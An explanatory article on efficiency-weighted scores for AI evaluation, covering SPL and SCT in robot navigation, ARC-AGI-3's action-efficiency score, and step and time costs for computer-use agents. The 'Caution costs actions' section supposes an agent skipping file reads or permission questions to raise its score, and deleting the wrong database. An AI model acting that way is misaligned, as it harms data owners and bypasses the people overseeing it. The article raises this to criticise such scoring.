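# Efficiency-weighted scoring as a measure of how quickly AI systems learn new skills

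## What efficiency-weighted scores are and what they are meant to measure

An efficiency-weighted score gives an AI system more credit for a success the fewer resources it used to achieve it. These resources may be moves in a game, metres travelled, training examples or money. Robot navigation researchers have used such scores since 2018 to grade simulated robots that find their way through buildings. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds the ARC-AGI series of intelligence tests, adapted the idea for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games that it uses to compare how quickly people and AI systems learn.

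The simpler grade is the *success rate*, the share of attempts in which the system reaches the goal, regardless of how efficiently it gets there. Suppose two simulated robots start in the same doorway of a building that neither has entered before, and the shortest route to the goal is ten metres. One robot walks ten metres and stops at the goal. The other looks into every room, doubles back, and stops at the goal after forty metres. If they repeat this in a hundred buildings, both have a success rate of 100%. The second robot may have no idea where to look, but it can still succeed by searching everywhere if the time limit is generous enough.

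An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from the start state to success, failure or a cut-off. An *action* is one move the agent (the system under test) makes in the environment, such as a step forward or a click on a square. Thinking between moves does not count as an action, however long it takes. *Action efficiency* is how few actions an agent needs, usually relative to some *reference performance* such as the shortest possible path or the number of actions a typical human player takes. *Sample efficiency* is how little experience or data a system needs to reach a given level of skill. *Skill acquisition* means becoming able to do a task one could not do before, as opposed to using a skill one already has.

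These are easy to confuse. A grandmaster who forces mate in four moves is acting very efficiently, but nobody could tell from those moves how many thousands of games she played to get that good. Counting moves on a familiar task measures proficiency in an existing skill. For the count to reflect learning, the test's designers have to make the task new and then consider how new it really is.

### Navigating to a point or to an object

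By 2018 navigation researchers were using so many incompatible tasks and rules that they could hardly compare their results. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, published the recommendations of a working group that they had convened to settle on common ones. They sorted the tasks by the kind of goal. In a *point-goal* task the agent receives coordinates, for instance a spot five metres north and ten metres east of where it stands. In an *object-goal* task it receives the name of a kind of object, such as "refrigerator" or "keys", and has to find one. That takes some knowledge of what a refrigerator looks like and which room people keep it in. (They also defined an area-goal task, with goals like "kitchen".)

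In some earlier studies, an episode ended in success as soon as the agent came near enough to the goal. Anderson and colleagues recommended against this because an agent can reach the goal by chance without recognising it. They proposed giving the agent a special action, DONE, to signal that it has finished, and judging its position only when it takes that action. An agent that never does so fails, even if it is standing on the goal. By default, the agent must be within twice its body width of the goal, measured along the shortest walkable path so that an agent on the wrong side of a wall doesn't count as close.

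Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, later defined success when the goal is an object. The agent must deliberately stop somewhere it can stand, within a set distance of the object's surface (they suggested starting with one metre). The object must also be in the agent's view or, in a looser version, the agent must be able to see it from there by turning its camera.

The stopping rule still decides a large share of results. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *StopWatch*, trained an agent to search by copying expert demonstrations, then tested it on kinds of object that had never been goals in training. It came within 0.25 metres of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. When they gave the same agent correct information about which objects were in view and how far away the goal was, it succeeded in 89%. So the agent could search well enough, and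 its main problem was failing to detect that it had arrived. In one episode a rival system, LightNav-0, came within 0.25 metres of a flower vase at step 40, turned away, and stopped 7.4 metres from it at step 280. The older rule would have counted that episode as a quick success.

Researchers can expose this kind of failure by also reporting an *oracle success rate*, which counts every episode in which the agent entered the success zone at any moment. A large gap between the two rates suggests that the agent has trouble knowing when to stop, as *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) explains.

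### Success weighted by Path Length

Having fixed what counts as a success, Anderson and colleagues wanted one number that would also reflect the route. They proposed Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL, which is the average of a score $e_i$ for each episode:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N}{N}, \qquad e_i = S_i \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test episodes, and $i$ indexes them. $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded in episode $i$ and 0 if it did not. $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. The score for a successful episode is the shortest path length divided by the agent's path length, capped at 1. The robot that walked ten metres to a goal ten metres away scores 10/10 = 1, and the one that walked forty scores 10/40 = 0.25. A failed episode scores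 0, whatever path the agent took. The cap is needed because an agent can succeed by stopping slightly short of the goal point, which can make $p_i$ slightly smaller than $\ell_i$ and push the ratio above 1.

Anderson and colleagues give three examples. An agent that succeeds in half its episodes, taking the shortest path each time, has an SPL of 0.5. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary also has an SPL of 0.5. An agent that succeeds half the time and walks twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.25.

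| Agent's record | Success rate | SPL | SPL ÷ success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time, by the shortest path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always succeeds, by a path twice the shortest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Succeeds half the time, by a path twice the shortest | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The two agents tie at 0.5 despite behaving very differently. One is efficient when it succeeds but often fails, while the other is dependable but slow. SPL alone can't distinguish them, which is a good reason to report the success rate next to it. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), a paper on a system for finding objects, still treats the two as the standard metrics of the task. SPL can never exceed the success rate, and the two are equal only if every successful path was the shortest possible. *EffiNav* (2026) divides SPL by the success rate to get the average efficiency of the successful episodes alone, as in the last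 column of the table. This ratio can make an agent that reaches only the easy goals look very efficient.

When the goal is a type of object, the shortest path is the one to the instance nearest the start. An agent that starts beside one chair and stops at another across the building has still found a chair, so Batra and colleagues count the run as a success, but with a low SPL.

Anderson and colleagues called SPL "rather stringent" and expected 0.5 to be a good level in reasonably complex buildings that the agent had not seen before. They added that measuring people's SPL in each set of buildings would give a more reliable threshold. Agents with good sensors were far above 0.5 on point-goal navigation by the following year, but it remains a demanding target on object-goal navigation with kinds of object absent from training. On that task, the best system that Liu and colleagues tested in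 October 2026 succeeded in 53.9% of episodes under the benchmark's official criterion, and in 69.6% after they had corrected faulty object labels and tightened the rule for where the agent may stop. SPL cannot exceed the success rate, so under the official criterion the system would need nearly perfect routes to reach 0.5.

### Efficient action without fast learning

The agent that passed the 0.5 mark on point goals also best illustrates what SPL leaves out. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot by reinforcement learning, which means letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. The robot could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. In buildings it had never entered, their best agent achieved an SPL of 0.969 on the validation set and 0.948 on the test set. It had no map, only a depth camera and a sensor for its position and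 heading. To score that close to 1, it had to follow nearly the same route as a planner that has the whole floor plan.

The agent reached this level after 2.5 billion steps of practice, which is about 80 years of human experience at one step per second. Reaching 90% of its peak performance took 100 million steps, or about three years. Its action efficiency was excellent, but its sample efficiency was very poor by human standards. SPL measures only action efficiency because its formula has no term for training. Wijmans and colleagues describe how the amount of training can change which method performs better. After 5 million steps of training, learned agents had done worse than classical programs that build a map and plan a route on it, but after 75 million steps they did better.

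Testing an agent in unseen buildings makes it cope with something new, but this solves only part of the problem. Anderson and colleagues insisted that researchers measure and report how much exposure an agent has had to the test building, which could be none, a recording of someone else's tour, a limited amount of exploration, or (as in some earlier work) days or weeks of training there. These categories do not cover 80 years of practice in other buildings. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that their agent had learned regularities in how people lay out homes and offices. If so, it could navigate a new apartment using a skill it already had.

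### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is also intended to make the task new. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces it as a set of 135 small turn-based games in which the player is not told the rules or the aim. The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours and has at most five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. According to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, the player is told which of these controls work in a given game, but has to find out what they do. The grid does not change between turns, so slow thinking is not penalised, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* leaves reasoning steps and tool calls out of the action count.

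Each game has at least six levels, which build on each other. The first is deliberately easy and serves as a wordless tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned, so a player who got through an early level by luck will probably struggle later. To keep prior knowledge from deciding the result, the designers used only very basic notions: objects that persist, simple geometry and physics, and things that pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

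The games fall into three sets:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play and which are easier than the rest
- 55 semi-private games, for testing commercial models through their developers' interfaces, with a small risk of leakage
- 55 fully private games, for the foundation's prize competition

The division exists to protect *first exposure*, meaning that the test-taker has never seen the environment before. To show what happens without it, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, without learning anything. For the same reason, each participant in the human tests reported in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* saw a game only once and had a single attempt at it. ARC Prize had also compared only first runs in the benchmark's earlier preview, to measure "learning efficiency, not memorization".

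On a first run, some actions go into exploring what the controls do and what the goal is, and the rest carry out a plan. If a player who already knows a level can finish it in 12 actions and a newcomer takes 30, roughly 18 of the newcomer's actions went into learning how the level works. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper makes this comparison with real players. It compares the estimated minimum for someone who understands the game with the best first-run performance, and attributes the difference to exploring and learning the mechanics. An action count can therefore provide evidence about learning, which a count of metres in a DD-PPO episode could not.

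The ARC Prize Foundation states that SPL inspired its score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). SPL compares a route with a shortest path on a map, which no newcomer could know, whereas RHAE compares the AI system's actions on each level with those of first-time human players. Navigation researchers used SPL to judge the quality of a route, but the foundation intends RHAE to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, which is how its co-founder François Chollet proposed to define intelligence in 2019. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes action efficiency as a measure of how much experience with an environment a system needed, which a completion rate would not show. By then the best scores had risen from below 1% in March to 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and keeps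 its memory.

The action count covers only experience "with an environment", so it begins at the first move. It excludes a language model's vast training, the navigation agent's 80 years of experience, and a person's past. A low count on first exposure is therefore decent evidence that the system worked out this game quickly. It is harder to say whether the system would be as quick to learn a skill far from anything in its training, which is the ability people usually mean by fast learning.

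Anyone who designs or relies on such a score has to decide whether evaluations should reward efficiency at all, since a slow success may do as much good or harm as a quick one. People who assess the risks of AI also need evidence on whether systems that learn quickly in small, safe environments tend to have dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or the ability to automate AI research. If so, a cheap set of games might give early warning of those capabilities, but otherwise a high score would only measure performance on the games.

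## Deciding whether efficiency belongs in the score

### Skill per unit of knowledge and experience

The case for rewarding efficiency rests largely on François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce the skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. In navigation, classical map-building programs relied on built-in knowledge, while the agent that Wijmans and colleagues trained relied on practice. Both may reach the goal, but their success doesn't show how they would cope with a task nobody had prepared them for.

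Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. This is the skill a system gains per unit of prior knowledge and experience, with more credit for tasks that depart further from both. For a single task it is roughly skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. The full formula, in slightly simplified notation, averages this over many tasks:

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

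- $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the system has to reach on it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on that task.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning a sequence of experiences that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that curriculum.
- $P_T$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts.
- $E_{T,C}$ stands for experience, the new and relevant information that the system receives along the way, as a share of the solution.
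- $GD_{T,C}$ is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the best solution to its training situations would supply.

The "solution" here is the shortest program that performs the task at the required level, and Chollet measures the shares by program length. Suppose the shortest program for playing a game well is 100 bits long. One system starts with 60 of those bits, picks up 30 from playing, and supplies the last 10 by generalising, so its ratio is 10/(60 + 30), or about 0.11. Another starts with 10, picks up 30 and supplies 60, for a ratio of 60/(10 + 30) = 1.5. Both systems end up equally good at the game, but the second scores far higher.

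A benchmark can only approximate this, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every task. ARC-AGI-3 requires only very basic prior knowledge, makes each game new, and uses the number of actions as a stand-in for experience. The stand-in is imperfect because a click that teaches the player nothing adds one to the action count but nothing to $E$, so the count also penalises an agent for searching badly. The count also doesn't adjust for the agent's prior knowledge. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), an interview with the research lab Tufa Labs, one of the lab's researchers points out that even small language models have the concept of a maze. This gives them a head start in any game that contains one.

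*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's proposal to define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is a manifestation of it. That weaker claim is enough for someone designing a score, since a test of how efficiently systems learn new skills is worth having even if intelligence includes other things.

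### A competition where actions only broke ties

In the summer of 2025, before the full benchmark existed, ARC Prize ran a small competition on six preview games, three public and three hidden. The goal was to complete as many levels as possible, and the number of actions only broke ties (*ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, 2025). Each agent had eight hours, and those that called commercial models also had to stay under $1,000. The results show what people build when efficiency hardly counts.

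The winner was StochasticGoose, which Dries Smit built at Tufa Labs. It completed 18 of the 25 hidden levels and took 255,964 actions. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* explains that a small neural network predicts whether each possible action will change the current picture. The agent favours actions that are predicted to change something, then trains the network on what happened. This avoids many useless clicks in a game with 4,096 places to click, most of which do nothing. In one public game, the agent made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it began to learn what was clickable.

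StochasticGoose does not work out what the goal is. It also wipes its network and memory at each new level, even though ARC Prize designed the levels to build on one another. Smit, who made it in two weeks to do as well as possible in the competition, told Machine Learning Street Talk that it was basically brute force. He did not think it was what Chollet wanted to see.

The agent that came third by levels explored more systematically, without any training. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how the agent divides each picture into single-colour patches and sorts them into five tiers by how clickable they look. It keeps a map of every picture it has seen and which action led from one to another. If the current picture has an untried action in the top tier, the agent tries it. Otherwise it takes the shortest known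 route to a picture that has one. Once no known picture has one, it moves on to the next tier.

This agent completed 12 hidden levels in 278,158 actions. It was held back by a bug that kept it from crossing off actions that reset the level, so it sometimes repeated them in a loop. In five later runs by Rudakov and colleagues, it completed a median of 16 hidden levels, and 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. The agent could be quick on easy levels, typically finishing the first level of the game vc33 in 9 steps. Level 6 took it about 69,000 steps, while *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the level requires about 50.

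ARC Prize also calculated an efficiency score for each entrant by comparing its actions on each completed level with preliminary data from human players. The two rankings below are based on figures in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which lists seven agents.

| Agent | Hidden levels completed | Actions | Efficiency score | Rank by levels | Rank by efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
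| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% | 1 | 1 |
| Blind Squirrel | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% | 2 | 3 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It (the graph explorer) | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% | 3 | 6 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% | 4 | 7 |
| Play Zero Agent | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% | 5 | 4 |
| Fluxonian | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% | 6 | 2 |
| Tomas Engine | 1 | 79 | 3.70% | 7 | 5 |

Weighting by efficiency moves the graph explorer down the ranking, as supporters of the weighting would hope. But StochasticGoose still wins, even though it uses brute force, and Tomas Engine, a language-model agent that crashed often and completed only one level, ranks just above an agent that completed twelve.

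Fluxonian's rise to second place is also hard to interpret. It uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to write programs that play the game, which sounds much closer to what Chollet had in mind. Rudakov and colleagues compared it with an agent that picks actions at random. With 4,000 actions per game, about as many as Fluxonian used, the random agent completed 6 hidden levels to Fluxonian's 5. They don't give an efficiency score for the random agent, so Fluxonian may well have been more efficient on the levels it completed. Still, a ranking that puts Fluxonian second should also show how many levels each agent completed.

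ARC Prize concluded that efficiency should count and made it part of the score for the full benchmark. Tufa Labs then dropped StochasticGoose and won the first mid-competition prize of 2026 with The Duck, a small language model that plays by writing and running Python programs (ARC Prize, 2026). The new score may not be the reason for this change, because ARC Prize made the games harder at the same time. StochasticGoose relied on the fact that, in the preview, an action that did nothing left the picture unchanged. In the new games, such an action still moves the timer bar. The designers also rejected any level beyond the tutorial that random play could beat within a million steps. These changes might have made StochasticGoose uncompetitive even under a plain success rate, so a designer worried about brute force should consider fixing the tasks before adding efficiency to the score.

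ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI systems even on games that both could finish. By September 2026, it had turned out to separate only brute-force methods from people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run at its highest reasoning setting with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which leading models that have understood a game generally finish it about as efficiently as people do. If that holds, completion alone will rank such models in much the same order as the weighted score. ARC Prize had to count actions to discover this, but it could have counted them without including them in the score.

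### What the single number hides

An agent that often fails and one that often wanders can get the same SPL, and scores for games can have the same problem. On the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, Symbolica ran its own agent on the 25 public games. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the agent scored 36.08%, passing 113 of 182 levels (62%) and finishing 7 of the 25 games (28%). The 36% is therefore not the share of levels or games that the agent solved. The gap between 62% and 36% reflects more than wandering, because the score also gives later levels more weight. One of the Tufa Labs researchers told Machine Learning Street Talk that the figure could mislead anyone who didn't look into it further.

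The score is no more informative near the top of the scale. Astra's run scored 98.6% with 51.7% fewer actions than the human baseline, while an agent that matched the baseline on every level would have scored 100%. Only the separate action counts show that Astra was far more efficient.

Some users don't care about efficiency, or give it much less weight than the formula does. Someone who asks an AI system to find a fault in a program mostly wants the fault found, and cares little whether the system opened ten files or forty. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports an explicit trade between cost and accuracy. On the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of tasks at $0.81 per task. With added software that made it revise its answers repeatedly, it solved 54% at $31 per task.

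Percentage points per dollar favour the cheap version by a factor of about 22. But suppose that a solved task is worth $V$ to the user and an unsolved one is worth nothing. The expensive version is the better choice when

$$0.54V - 31 > 0.31V - 0.81$$

which works out at any $V$ above roughly $131. A hobbyist should take the cheap version and a drug company probably shouldn't, and no single weighting of success against cost can be right for both of them.

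### Caution costs actions

Efficiency scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. Researchers in social navigation, who build robots that move among people, make this complaint about path-length scores such as SPL. Suppose the shortest route to a goal is ten metres and runs between two people having a conversation. A robot that pushes between them gets an SPL of 1 for the episode, while one that goes around them covers twelve metres and gets 10/12, or 0.83. SPL doesn't penalise waiting, since a robot that stands still to let someone through a door travels no further. A score based on time or the number of steps would penalise waiting as well as detours.

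Software agents face the same pressure. Reading a file before overwriting it takes an action, and so does asking the owner whether an old folder is safe to delete. If the score is divided by the number of actions, an agent can raise it by skipping both.

*ARC-AGI-3* makes nearly the opposite claim. It treats risk as one of the resources that an action count covers, alongside data, time and computation, on the grounds that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards in the environment. That is correct if every action is about equally dangerous. If each one has a probability $q$ of doing harm, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one accident in $a$ actions is

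$$1 - (1 - q)^a$$

and this does rise with $a$. The trouble is that careful agents take extra actions precisely in order to lower $q$. Take an agent that needs 20 moves, each with a 1% chance of harm. Its chance of an accident is about 18%. Now let it make a harmless check before every move, and let the checks reduce the danger of each move to 0.1%. It takes 40 actions, and its chance of an accident falls to about 2%. A score inversely proportional to the action count would halve.

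ARC Prize's claim is reasonable enough within the games. At worst, a player loses progress and has to replay part of the game, which takes more actions, so the action count already reflects accidents. The games contain no bystanders and nobody to ask for permission. Outside the games, the count often doesn't reflect the damage. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong database may finish its task in fewer actions than one that stopped to check.

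A designer who still wants to weight by efficiency in such settings can score any episode with serious harm as 0, however short it was. It also helps to leave checks and questions to people out of the count, perhaps up to a limit so that the agent doesn't ask about everything. Neither rule determines how wide a detour a robot should make around a conversation. For behaviour like this, intrusions and near-collisions are better reported as separate figures.

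### Keeping success and cost apart

The simplest alternative to a weighted score is to publish the success rate and efficiency side by side, so that readers can see which one changed. But averaging efficiency over successful episodes only, as SPL divided by the success rate does, makes an agent that solves only easy tasks look too efficient. ARC Prize avoided this problem when it compared two ways of running Astra. It counted tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) only on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that both ways had solved. ARC Prize reports that the version that preserved the model's reasoning used 49% fewer tokens on those combinations. However, this method leaves out the hardest tasks, where only one of the systems succeeded.

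With more than a few systems, a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical is easier to read than pairs of numbers. The reader looks for systems that no other system beats on both. ARC Prize gives scores and costs for Astra at six reasoning settings in each of two harnesses. In the standard harness, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write down, the highest setting scored 62.7% for $26,098, about half the cost of the setting with no reasoning, which scored 35.2% for $49,791. Across all twelve runs, only two are worth considering on these figures, one that scored 98.6% for $17,332 and one that scored 99.9% for $18,817, because every other run cost more and scored lower than at least one of them.

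ARC Prize's own leaderboard is a plot of this kind, but its vertical axis shows the efficiency-weighted score. This separates dollar cost from the score but still combines level completion and action count in one number, so readers can't tell whether a low-scoring agent failed to complete levels or completed them inefficiently. Plotting levels completed against actions taken would show the difference.

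The remaining option is to fix a budget and count successes within it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes one such rule, which gives competition entries $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. An advantage of a budget is that an agent that checks its work gets the same credit as one that rushes, as long as it finishes within the budget.

Choosing the limit is difficult. With 4,000 actions per game, Rudakov and colleagues' graph explorer completed 19 levels. With eight hours, which allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, it completed 30. Either figure could be reported as the main result, and the second makes the method look much stronger. The limit should be based on the intended use if there is one, such as what a customer will pay or how long a robot's battery lasts. Otherwise, it's safer to report results at several limits, which amounts to drawing the plot.

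### Matching the score to the question

Which of these to use depends on what the reader wants to know:

- **How quickly does this system learn something new?** Weight success by efficiency, test on first exposure, and print the completion rate next to the score.
- **Will it do this job with the resources we have?** Count successes within that budget.
- **Which system offers the best trade, when users differ in what they can spend?** Plot success against cost.
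- **Why did it do badly, or what changed between versions?** Report success and cost separately, task by task.

If the actions can hurt someone, the harms need their own figure in all four cases.

Anyone who combines success and efficiency in one score should also state how much of one the formula trades for the other. Under SPL, doubling the length of every path lowers an agent's score as much as failing half its episodes. If the score's users wouldn't accept that trade-off, they need a different formula or two separate numbers.

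## Choosing which cost to count

A designer who rewards efficiency must choose what the agent should use less of. Six costs come up in practice, and a system that looks efficient by one may look wasteful by another.

| Cost | What becomes expensive | What stays free | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Detours | Turning on the spot, pausing, thinking | Possible if people can travel the same route |
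| Actions | Every move, including exploratory ones | Thinking between moves | Possible if both have the same controls |
| Elapsed time | Slow movement, slow thinking, slow equipment | Extra processors working in parallel | Possible, but depends on the machines |
| Training samples | Practice in the test environment | Earlier experience, computation between samples | Covers practice in that environment only |
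| Tokens | Long reasoning, long histories | The size of the model | None |
| Money | Anything with a price | Anything the price leaves out | Possible, but depends on wages and price lists |

### Distance and driving time

SPL measures efficiency only by distance travelled, so a robot can turn back and forth in a doorway for a minute without lowering its score. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) argued that ignoring time favours a clumsy way of driving. The robots in most navigation studies, like the one that Wijmans and colleagues trained, could only drive straight or stop and turn. Many real robots can also steer while moving, and for them the shortest path is often not the fastest.

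In the simulated tests, the robots drove at up to 0.25 metres per second and turned at up to 10 degrees per second. At top speed, a right-angle turn on the spot takes nine seconds. Suppose the shortest route is five metres long and has one such turn. The robot needs 20 seconds to drive it and 9 to turn, 29 in all. If it instead follows a 5.5-metre curve around the corner without slowing down, it arrives after 22 seconds. SPL gives the slower run a perfect 1 and the faster one 0.91.

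Success weighted by Completion Time (SCT) replaces the two lengths with times. For one episode,

$$\text{SCT} = S \times \frac{T}{\max(C,\ T)}$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $C$ is the time the agent took, and $T$ is the shortest possible time. If 22 seconds is the best possible time in the example, the curved run scores 1 and the stop-and-turn run scores 22/29, or 0.76.

$T$ is harder to find than a shortest path because it depends on how the robot moves and which way it faces at the start. Yokoyama and colleagues wrote a planner that uses the floor plan, samples random positions, links them with arcs the robot could drive, and keeps improving the route. The result is an estimate, and the agents under test don't have access to it.

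They trained one agent that had to stop to turn and two that could steer while driving, one with six combinations of speed and turning rate and the other with fifteen. The table shows the agents' results on 497 episodes in buildings they had not trained in. To keep failures from distorting the comparison, the two scores cover only the 87% of episodes in which all the agents, including versions trained with a different reward, succeeded.

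| Agent | Success rate, all episodes | SPL, shared successes | SCT, shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops to turn | 94.0% | 0.949 | 0.718 |
| Steers while driving, 6 options | 98.8% | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| Steers while driving, 15 options | 95.8% | 0.897 | 0.911 |

SPL ranks the stop-and-turn agent first, while SCT ranks it last by a wide margin. The metrics also disagreed in a test with a real robot in an apartment, though it included only twelve runs. The steering agent took 48 seconds on average and the stop-and-turn agent took 74, over almost the same distance (7.0 metres against 6.8). The stop-and-turn agent scored slightly higher on SPL (0.91 to 0.89), but the steering agent scored higher on SCT (0.57 to 0.37).

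The reward used in training also matters. Developers usually reward an agent for progress along the shortest path, but this apparently taught the six-option agent to drive worse. When Yokoyama and colleagues gradually removed that part of the reward, the agent's SCT over all episodes rose from 0.82 to 0.89, and its success rate rose from 93% to 99%.

A designer who adopts SCT has to decide whose best time to use for $T$. Yokoyama and colleagues used the steering robot's best time for all three agents, so the stop-and-turn agent could not have scored 1 on any route with a sharp corner. This is the right choice for someone buying a robot, who wants to know which one arrives first. For someone judging the software alone, comparing each robot's time with the best time its body allows would be fairer.

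In simulation, SCT also ignores the time spent computing each decision. Each decision lasts one simulated second, however long the computer takes to make it, so completion time is effectively the number of decisions. Slow computation increases completion time only when the task is timed by a real clock.

### Steps and waiting time at a computer

Elapsed time matters a great deal for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs in a document. They estimate that a person with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds.

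To find out what took the most time, they ran two leading agents of the day, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday tasks in programs such as spreadsheets and browsers. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took about 3% of Agent S2's time and 1% of GTA1's. Almost all the rest was spent on calls to large models, which planned the next step and checked or compared the results. Later steps took up to three times as long as early ones because at each step the agent sent the model the history of all previous steps.

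A step count is therefore a poor guide to waiting time. When asked to create a user account with access to a single folder, Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. GTA1 took 54 steps on the same task but nearly twice as long, because it generated several plans at every step and had a model choose between them.

For the comparison with people, two graduate students worked out the fewest steps needed for each of the 369 tasks, checked each other's work, and confirmed that the steps succeed. They first counted every click or keystroke command as a separate step. In a second count, they grouped actions that a person could carry out from the same view of the screen, such as clicking on a field, typing a name and pressing Enter, into one step. Spreadsheet tasks take an average of 13.2 steps by the first count and 4.5 by the second.

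Abhyankar and colleagues then graded the published runs of 16 agents with a Weighted Efficiency Score (WES):

$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{h_t}{a_t}\right)\times\left(1-\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{fail}}}{M}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 if not, $h_t$ is the human step count, and $a_t$ is the agent's. The second bracket penalizes slow failures: $\bar{a}_{\text{fail}}$ is the average number of steps on failed tasks and $M$ is the maximum allowed. Agent S2, running on Gemini 2.5, had the highest success rate, 41.4%. Its WES was 15.6% with single actions and 9.6% with grouped ones.

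Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. These multiples are 41.4 divided by 15.6 and by 9.6, so they also include the penalty for slow failures and don't measure how many extra steps the agents took on tasks they completed. The penalty depends on the step limit, which differed between agents. An agent whose failures last 40 steps on average keeps 20% of its score under a limit of 50 steps and 60% under a limit of 100.

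The delays have since shrunk. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran newer agents on identical virtual machines, using 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld as a whole. They started the clock when the agent received its instructions and stopped it when the agent finished or ran out of time or steps. GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, scored 90.8% and took 90 seconds per task. Four other configurations tied at 91.6%, and a comparison of three of them shows how much depends on the choice of cost:

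| Average per task | GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | Claude Opus 5 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests containing actions | 7.1 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| Individual actions | 19.9 | 20.0 | 26.9 |
| Tokens written | 2,060 | 1,564 | 3,735 |
| Seconds | 127 | 127 | 136 |
| Dollars | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

Astra looks more than twice as efficient as Gemini when steps are counted as requests, but no more efficient when they are counted as actions. The two are equally fast, but Gemini costs less than a sixth as much. Request and action counts differ because an agent can click, type and press Enter in one message. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra to one action per message, its score stayed the same but its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Anyone who publishes a step count should say whether it counts requests or actions.

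Elapsed time has the advantage that users feel it directly, but it depends on equipment that has little to do with the agent. The standard OSWorld software waits two seconds after every action. When Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returned a screenshot within milliseconds, Astra at its low setting slowed from 90 seconds to 99. It often received the screenshot before the program had reacted and had to look again. The speed of the model provider's servers also affects the result and can change from month to month. Times are comparable only if the tester runs all the agents on the same machines at around the same time.

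Counting tokens avoids measuring time, but it can make a slower, less successful setting look efficient. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 1,598 tokens per task at low reasoning effort and 4,125 at medium. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. The low setting required 56 model calls per task and took 492 seconds, compared with 33 calls and 268 seconds at medium, and it scored 33.6% instead of 57.6%.

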